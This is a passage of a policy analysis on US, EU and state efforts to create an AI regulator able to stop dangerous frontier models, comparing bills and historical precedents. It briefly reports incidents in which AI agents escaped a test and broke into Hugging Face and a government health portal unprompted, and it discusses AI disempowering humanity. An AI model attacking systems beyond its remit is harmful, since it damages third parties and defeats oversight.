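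The European Commission's power under the AI Act is weaker than the FDA's power over drugs, because a company can release a model without anyone's permission. The Act also mostly covers models put on the European market, so the Commission probably could not have acted against the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

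In the United States, only states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The version that New York legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the clause that came closest to preventive power.

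Illinois requires outside audits of large developers. An auditor might discover a danger that a company had missed or hidden, but cannot order the company to act on it. All three states can punish companies that break disclosure rules, but none can keep a model off the market because it is dangerous.

The federal government responded with a voluntary agreement. At the end of September, President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives met behind closed doors and signed a White House accord on safety principles. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments have no legal force, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

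On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the name he now prefers for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior technology official from the Defense Department and the head of the federal personnel office. The force coordinates government dealings with AI companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models, MeriTalk reported.

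The force is a new committee of existing government officials. Some of them have legal powers through their jobs, but they had those powers before October. When Trump first promised the force, he said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with anything bad. Courts mostly act after harm has happened, so relying on them amounts to deciding against preventive power.

### Four proposals

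Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give a federal body power to stop a dangerous model. These are the four most developed.

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What they could do | What would trigger it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | A serious incident | In a House committee |
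| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approve or refuse models before release | Training above 10²⁵ operations | In House and Senate committees |
| National AI Charter Act | A new National AI Charter Authority, and Congress | Grant charters, approve high-risk systems, shut systems down | Doing business as an AI company | A framework with no bill text |

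Two of the four would create an agency. The other two would give new powers to existing departments, so dating American AI regulation by when agencies were founded would miss them.

The Kill Switch Act was the most direct response to the Hugging Face incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Under the bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. It could fine a company $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a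 day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The Hugging Face attack started inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Congress filled a similar gap in the 1933 drug bill after the elixir deaths and before the final vote.

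The coverage test could also miss new models. It covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If that means revenue from the particular model, a new model would escape the rules during its first year on sale, when people know least about what it can do. The fines would work well against the smallest company covered, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, but they would deter a much larger company less.

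Homeland Security would also have to wait for an incident before ordering a shutdown, a position similar to the FAA's on passenger safety in private spaceflight. The bill would still give the department some preventive power, because an order after a first, small incident could prevent a second, larger one.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors. The bill would let the government intervene earlier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company was only using it internally. That could cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Federal coal-mine inspectors have had a comparable power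 since 1952.

The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish details of each model, assess its risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would not require a licence. The emergency power would depend on a Commerce Secretary willing to use it. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business. In November, members of Congress criticised its secretary, Howard Lutnick, for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain restricted AI chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

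The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, before the break-in. In the autumn of 1937, too, a disaster occurred while a bill was already under discussion. In 2026, however, nobody had died, and the bill was weeks old rather than four years old.

The main fight over the bill is about state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois do. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, and 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, making the federal rules a minimum. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version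 would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### A department that could refuse

The strongest of the bills is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the House the next day. It would require companies to submit plans to a new cabinet department before starting development and to get its final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would be premarket approval, the power Congress gave drug regulators in 1938.

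The House bill would also pause work on large AI systems while the department got started. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the bill covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the new secretary would adjust every year. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already out. The pause would give companies a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly, but a government that disliked the law could prolong the pause, or end it early, by how it staffed the department.

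The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would supervise the destruction of any such system. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty". Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and could also be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years.

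The definition would cause disputes. The summary covers systems that match humans across "a broad range" of tasks, while The Standard describes the bill as covering AI that surpasses humans in most fields. The best models of 2026 arguably meet the first test already, but the second is much harder to meet. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a broad set of improvements had become unacceptable. Parliament avoided this kind of dispute over embryos by setting a clear limit of fourteen days. The training threshold is also a clear number, but it measures the computing used to train a model, which only roughly indicates what the model can do.

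Some people who want regulation think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington released a framework for AI company charters, modeled on bank charters, on 1 October (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years. A new authority would issue charters to companies worth less than $1 billion, but larger companies would need approval from Congress. Nearly every developer of frontier AI is worth far more than that, so Congress would be licensing the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe.

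The authority would still oversee the big companies after Congress had approved them. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Charter fees would pay for the authority. But only part of the framework concerns catastrophe. It also covers union seats on boards, payments to the public and a ban on owning both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them, and it doesn't define "AI company". A bill with so many purposes would draw opposition for reasons unrelated to safety.

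Other proposals are less developed. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency. Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead model testing and verification, adding to the work CAISI already does.

### September in the Senate

Two House bills appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but the Senate became active only in September, after more warnings from inside the industry. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own kill-switch bill, Sanders was promising his ban, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, already had a safety bill. Senators expected none of the three to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan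 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Kennedy tried to pass his bill quickly, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to the investment blog post *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). The House then left for seven weeks of campaigning. Everett and Gold (2026) had already judged on 16 September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone.

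Timing partly explains the lack of a law. The elixir deaths came in the autumn of 1937, and Congress had most of the following year to finish the drug law before its elections. The Hugging Face attack came in July of an election year, when members had few working weeks left. Even with more time, Congress took about eight months to pass the new-drug clause into law after 105 deaths, so five months without a law after a near miss isn't very surprising.

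### An election partly about AI

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that the party had "leaned on AI skepticism". AI came up in an estimated 40 percent of congressional races, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

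That poll is weak evidence that voters want an agency for AI catastrophe, because the question combined AI with data centres. People object to data centres near their homes because of the electricity and water they use, and voters passed more than 40 local ballot measures to restrict them. Someone who voted for one of those measures may have no opinion about whether an AI model could attack a bank. But politicians respond to what they think an election meant, and many of the winners had promised to regulate AI.

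The winners also include people with bills ready. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu as chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, won a seat in the House and proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. According to TechRadar, Sanders said he would revive his ban in January. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

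Democrats can't pass these laws on their own. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, or fewer representatives if Democrats win some of the last undecided House seats. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk".

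### Who gets to write the law

Democrats disagree about which committee should handle AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Congress creates select committees for particular subjects. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the same demand of the two men competing to lead Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer, who had not said where he stood, won the leadership vote on 1 December.

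Most of the people who would lose authority to a new committee doubt that Congress needs one. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democratic nominee for speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. By November, some incoming House chairs were lobbying against one.

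A select committee would not be a regulator, but this dispute could matter as much as the bills. A similar dispute, between the FDA and the FTC over advertising, killed the drug bill in 1936, and AI touches more committees than medicine did. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee, the Sanders bill is with the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Casar bill is with the House Oversight Committee. According to the Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), Maria Cantwell of Washington is likely to chair Senate Commerce and Robert Garcia of California to chair House Oversight. Cantwell has her own AI framework, centred on reporting incidents. Garcia has talked mainly about investigating the Trump administration.

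More than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who would refuse money from the technology industry's political committees, write binding rules and protect state laws. House members have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran among its leaders. It plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and report to Congress, but it has no legal authority to make companies cooperate.

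### The president's objection

Trump has opposed licensing throughout. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, though it includes some national security measures. In September he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

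His administration has also opposed much milder rules. In February it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. Voters apparently did not hold the bill against him, though they may have had other reasons to prefer him.

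After the November elections Trump softened his tone. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working with Democrats, as *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports. He did not say which guardrails he would accept, and he did not want rules that would put the United States behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In fact, companies in China have had to pass a government security review since 2023 before offering a chatbot to the public, although the reviewers concentrate on political content.

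A president who accepted reporting and audits but not licences could sign something like the FRONTIER Act without its emergency power. The United States would then have a federal version of what three states already have.

### Which bodies can stop a model?

The European Commission is the only body covered here with preventive power over frontier AI, apart from China's reviewers, who mostly do censorship. Its AI Office was founded in 2024 and gained its powers in 2026, and Europe has had no AI catastrophe, so it would count as a "before" case in the table. The July attack did not produce it, because the European Parliament had already voted for the law in March 2024.

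The British institute, CAISI, the state offices in California and New York, and Illinois's auditors have no preventive power. Nobody has said what powers the Super Intelligence Force has, but its announced job is coordination. The American row would read "body only", the same as for genetic engineering. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would change that entry without creating an agency. The Kill Switch Act would change it only in part, because Homeland Security could not order a shutdown until something had gone wrong.

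## How far do the precedents carry over to AI?

Almost everyone who proposes an American regulator for frontier AI names an older body as the model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found calls for an "FDA for AI" as early as 2017. By 2026 others had suggested copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FAA, the nuclear industry's INPO and the body that regulates American stockbrokers. These bodies have very different powers, and they arose under conditions that AI only partly shares.

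### What people want to copy

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rule-making in the Obama White House, argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that a new commission is needed "now" because of current risks and growing public concern. He adds sixteen design notes that he calls tentative. He leans towards five commissioners rather than a single head, because a group deliberates more. They could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether they should license AI companies, but even without licensing, the emergency orders would give the commission preventive power.

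*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new agency with a wider job. It would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. The paper argues that Congress never passed proper laws for data brokers, search engines or cloud computing, so officials keep stretching laws written for something else. It compares this to "technical debt" in software, where hasty code makes every later change harder. The agency's breadth has drawbacks, since Kelly's study of thirteen American agencies found that large ones tend to be harder to create and that a vague scope causes confusion.

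The heads of the leading AI companies favor different precedents. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the FAA that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. His US-led forum would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

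Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a Standards Body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, the government could require models to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

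David Victor, the policy scholar who advises INPO, would start by having a few large American AI companies review one another's work, with others joining later. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules, and that INPO does the first. He stresses that reviewers who don't know what they are looking for can be worse than nothing. Companies would be reluctant to lend their best engineers, but he thinks enough good engineers worry about AI to staff an independent body.

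Others would build up a profession of outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" like the one Congress set up for accountants in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The paper defines four levels of assurance and says that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

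| Proposal | Older body | Who would run it | Could it stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Regulatory Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, loosely | Federal commissioners | Yes, in an emergency; licensing undecided |
| Expert technology agency | None in particular | Federal officials | It would enforce testing rules; other powers unspecified |
| "FAA for AI" | FAA | Federal officials | Yes, from the first day |
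| "FINRA for AI" | FINRA | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Only after testing became compulsory |
| "IAEA for AI" | IAEA | A group of countries led by the United States | Only by denying access to models and markets |
| Peer review | INPO | The companies | No |

### The case against an FDA for AI

Opponents of a new agency mostly attack the drug analogy. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then played the remark down. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied to Hassett that patients die because the FDA delays good medicines. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that reached Americans three years after Europeans. Officials get the blame when a drug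 they approved hurts someone, but rarely when patients die waiting, so they err towards delay.

The newsletter expects approval to work worse for AI than for drugs, because a general-purpose model has uses across the whole economy and may be obsolete within 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. It also argues that paperwork favours big companies, and that requiring government approval for a tool that produces speech may breach the First Amendment. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* made the argument about delay in 2023, and added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had regulated nuclear power "to near death".

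The point about blame is good, and it would apply to any body that approves models. The comparison of times is weaker. The 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and companies spend most of that time on their own laboratory work and trials. The FDA aims to review an ordinary application in about ten months. Hassabis asks for up to 30 days, half of the 60 that Congress gave drug officials in 1938. But Congress abolished that deadline in 1962, so a critic can fairly ask how long a 30-day limit would remain in place.

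Reason's nuclear example has a similar problem. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Regulation added to their costs, but it was only one of several causes of the decline in orders.

The drug analogy has another weakness that matters more for catastrophes. The FDA mainly controls what companies sell, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A rule about releases would have missed them. Hassabis's plan drew the same criticism. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi's newsletter post collecting replies to him, includes one reader's question about whether a company that built a powerful model and only used it internally would be exempt. Anthropic's June proposal seems to share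 the gap, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as letting the government block or reverse deployments.

Nuclear licensing fits better here, because a company needed a permit before building a reactor and a licence before running it. Recombinant DNA fits better still. In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor separated the risks of inventing something dangerous from the risks of operating it. He said the lessons of nuclear power were about operation, and for invention he pointed to genetic engineering, where an organism can escape from the laboratory. The NIH guidelines regulated experiments as well as products, but they had no legal force over private companies, which now do most of the work in frontier AI.

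### Private companies that ask for rules

The American government could license reactors early because it already owned the technology and the fuel. It owns no frontier AI company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Government ownership often appears in them as a major difference, along with the speed of AI and the difficulty of inspecting software.

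Some researchers look to computer chips as a substitute, since few companies can make them and a government could control them somewhat as it controls uranium. Hatz reports that the comparison is limited because chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, and because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Controlling chips would therefore work best before a company trains a model, and much less well after someone steals it.

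A privately owned industry can get a regulator early. Airlines were private in 1926, and they asked for federal licences because they needed passengers to trust them. AI companies also need public confidence, and their requests for regulation are one of the strongest reasons to expect an agency before a disaster. But in 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain scale, and three years later Congress had not created one.

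A company can also ask for regulation without accepting a regulator that can block its models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a model. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and testing and let developers pay their own evaluators. The government could have blocked a model only under conditions so strict that critics doubted it would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

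Critics also suspect that the big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Large vaccine makers had a similar motive in 1902, and Congress still created a working licensing system. Self-interest is therefore a poor reason to reject a proposal, though it does justify checking who could stop a model under that proposal, and when.

Victor and Hassabis would both begin with something short of a regulator, but the precedents are less encouraging for that approach than they look. In both securities and nuclear power, the public regulator came first and gave the private body much of its force. The SEC opened in 1934, and the brokers' association that later became part of FINRA registered with it in 1939. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and utilities founded INPO in 1979. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that courts have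 tied its legitimacy to SEC supervision.

Victor accepts most of this. He told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation happened because a government was ready to do something worse, and he wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the American government seems to have lost that ability, whoever is president. His plan therefore relies on the fear of disaster, on lawsuits and on the companies' shared reputation.

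British embryo research is the best example on the other side, since its voluntary licensing body came before the legal one. But scientists set that body up only after MPs had voted to ban most of their research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might frighten AI companies in the same way if it came close to passing, but so far it has stayed in committee.

### A danger that experts dispute

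In 1946 nobody in Congress doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Hatz finds that several writers contrast this with AI, where there is no such agreement about the risks. Recombinant DNA seems a closer match to AI, since experts warned of a harm that had not happened and then disagreed about how likely it was.

The AI experts are much further apart. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that Hassabis had not mentioned how large the disagreement is. Soares put the competing estimates of the chance of total catastrophe at about 5 percent and at 50 percent or more. By contrast, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, thinks existing laws and incentives are enough.

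Biologists lowered their estimates of the danger within about three years, because they could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Public evidence of danger from AI instead grew in 2026, when agents escaped from a test and entered a government's health portal. Those incidents show that some AI agents will break into computers nobody told them to attack. They provide little evidence about whether a future system could disempower humanity, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

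The campaign for a DNA law collapsed when reassuring results arrived. Advocates of an AI agency are less likely to lose support that way, because AI researchers are unlikely to produce equally convincing results soon. But opponents can also hold out, because no single result short of a disaster is likely to prove them wrong.

### Commissioners whom the president can fire

Sunstein would like his commission to be independent of political control, but he doubts that Congress can now make it so. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. President Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, saying only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The 1914 law that created the FTC let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

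The Court held that this limit was unconstitutional. It had upheld the same limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, which had been the legal basis for independent agencies ever since. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that all that remains of the old case is its observation about an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The Court reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, called the decision "grievously wrong". So far the Court has treated the Federal Reserve differently, letting Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continues.

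A commission that fines AI companies and orders them to stop training would plainly exercise executive power. Congress could still create it, give it five members and require it to publish its findings, but a president could fire its commissioners without cause. Sunstein suggests that the president might publicly promise not to, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. Hassabis's Standards Body would have the same problem, because the SEC would oversee it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026), and SEC commissioners are probably just as easy to fire now.

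How much this matters depends on the precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was designed to be independent, but the FDA and the FAA sit inside departments whose heads the president can fire. Frances Kelsey worked in such a department when she kept thalidomide off the American market. The duty to promote the industry they regulated did the most damage at the Atomic Energy Commission and its Japanese counterpart, and Congress can still avoid giving an AI agency that duty.

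But Kelsey had no president urging her to hurry. Trump treats AI as a race with China, and a commissioner who delayed an American model would be slowing the United States in that race. The ruling removes the legal protection that commissioner would once have had. It may also make Democrats less willing to give strong licensing powers to a body that Trump would control until January 2029.

### A disaster nobody can learn from

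In every precedent, people who survived the disaster wrote the law that followed. Congress passed a bad steamboat law in 1838 and fixed it fourteen years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its rules on training and evacuation after Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed most of humanity or took lasting control of human institutions, nobody could make that kind of correction.

We cannot estimate how likely this is from the history of regulation, because a civilisation that had suffered such a disaster would not be around to record it. Every recorded catastrophe is one that a society could recover from, so the record makes waiting look safer than it is for a technology that could do worse.

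Society could recover from most disasters that fit the Californian definition. An AI-driven cyberattack that cost $2 billion would be a catastrophe in this report's sense, but governments could still respond to it. People who expect several disasters of that size before anything worse can treat the first as a warning. But people who think the first serious failure could be unrecoverable have to reject waiting for a disaster before regulating, however often that worked in the past.

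### Why seven in fifteen is not a forecast

A regulator had preventive power before the first catastrophe in seven of the fifteen historical cases, but this does not mean that an AI agency has a 47 percent chance of coming first. The order in each case depended on how fast the government was moving towards a regulator and how fast the industry was moving towards a disaster, and both speeds varied between fields. Before 1954, for example, private reactors were illegal in the United States, so none could have an accident.

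A simple model separates the two speeds. Suppose that, as long as neither event has happened, a government creates an agency at a steady rate *a* per year, and a catastrophe strikes at a steady rate *d* per year. In any short period the chance of an agency is proportional to *a* and the chance of a catastrophe to *d*. So whenever the first of the two events arrives, the chance that it is the agency is

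P(agency first) = a / (a + d).

If *a* is 10 percent a year and *d* is 5 percent, the agency comes first with probability 10/15, or about 67 percent. If *d* is 20 percent instead, the probability falls to 10/30, or about 33 percent, even though the government has done nothing differently.

These rates are invented, and steady rates are unrealistic. A president who opposes licensing can keep *a* near zero for years, and *d* may rise as models improve. The last three rows of the table don't assume steady rates.

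| Agency rate *a* | Disaster rate *d* | Chance that the agency comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Zero for two years, then 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Zero for two years, then 10% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 5%, doubling every two years | 37% |

A two-year wait, roughly what remains of Trump's term, lowers the agency's chances by 7 points if disasters are unlikely and by 11 if they are likely. Rising danger lowers them more. In the last row, *d* starts at 5 percent, but its growth alone cuts the agency's chances almost in half.

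The model can also include disasters that nobody recovers from. If one first catastrophe in ten were unrecoverable, the chance of one happening before any agency existed would be a tenth of *d* / (*a* + *d*), or about 7 percent with *a* at 10 percent and *d* at 20 percent.

Several events of 2026 probably raised *a*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which AI mattered to many voters, and their leaders include the sponsor of a shutdown bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. A state may therefore give an office real power before the federal government does. Three rival companies also published plans for outside testing.

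Other events lowered *a*. Trump's executive order on AI rules out compulsory licences, and his veto could stop any bill that lacks wide Republican support. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Committee chairs are defending their jurisdiction. Reformers also disagree about whether they want audits, licences or a ban, which could leave each proposal short of votes.

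The evidence on *d* is thinner. Agents that attack real targets without instructions make a costly cyberattack more likely, and so does the competition that Victor blames for firms' reluctance to slow down. Other developments make one less likely. In September, KPBS noted reports that OpenAI would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Victor thinks lawsuits over the escapes will push companies to contain their systems, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August. Nobody has a good way to turn these facts into a yearly rate.

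Soares does not specify a period, but if his figures of 5 and 50 percent were the chances of total catastrophe over twenty years, they would be equivalent to about 0.3 and 3.5 percent a year. The rate for any disaster with more than 50 victims would be higher. With estimates of *d* that differ by a factor of ten or more, the model produces a very wide range of answers.

### Can near misses do a disaster's work?

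If a government responds to small failures as it would to a disaster, the country can learn with much less harm, but the record is mostly discouraging. Neither the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 nor the stuck valve at Davis-Besse led to a new agency, and years of midair collisions did less to make Congress act than one crash over the Grand Canyon.

Thalidomide is the main exception. Congress passed a drug law within three months of the public learning how narrowly Americans had avoided its harm. But Congress had a bill ready and could point to thousands of injured children abroad, and neither 2026 incident had comparable victims. Victor wrote in September that probably none of the AI escapes so far was enough even to inspire serious self-regulation.

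A near miss is also open to opposite interpretations. Advocates of regulation can say that only luck prevented a disaster, while opponents can say that the safeguards held or that nobody was hurt. After a disaster, opponents have much less room to argue this, and there are witnesses such as the bereaved mother in the elixir case.

The events of June 2026 complicate this, because Washington acted on fear alone. Before any break-in became public, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. American officials can therefore already stop some models with export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals,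 although no American body has preventive power designed for frontier AI.

Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less open, less accountable and less stable than a statute. The episode could make an agency more likely if companies come to prefer written rules to sudden orders, or less likely if officials decide they already have the power they need.

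Repeated near misses can raise the chance of an agency coming first. Suppose two a year become public and each has a 5 percent chance of leading to an agency. Together they would add about 10 points to *a*. If *a* started at 10 percent and *d* was 20, the chance of an agency coming first would rise from 33 to 50 percent, or to about 38 percent if each near miss had only a 1 percent chance. A run of near misses is also evidence that *d* is higher than people had thought, which cancels some of the gain.

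Serious failures can lead to reform even when they cause few deaths, as happened in the electricity industry. Victor cites a giant blackout in the north-eastern United States, after which power companies set up their own body to improve reliability because they feared heavier government regulation. The blackout happened in 1965, and the companies founded their council in 1968. Its standards remained voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people and cost billions of dollars.

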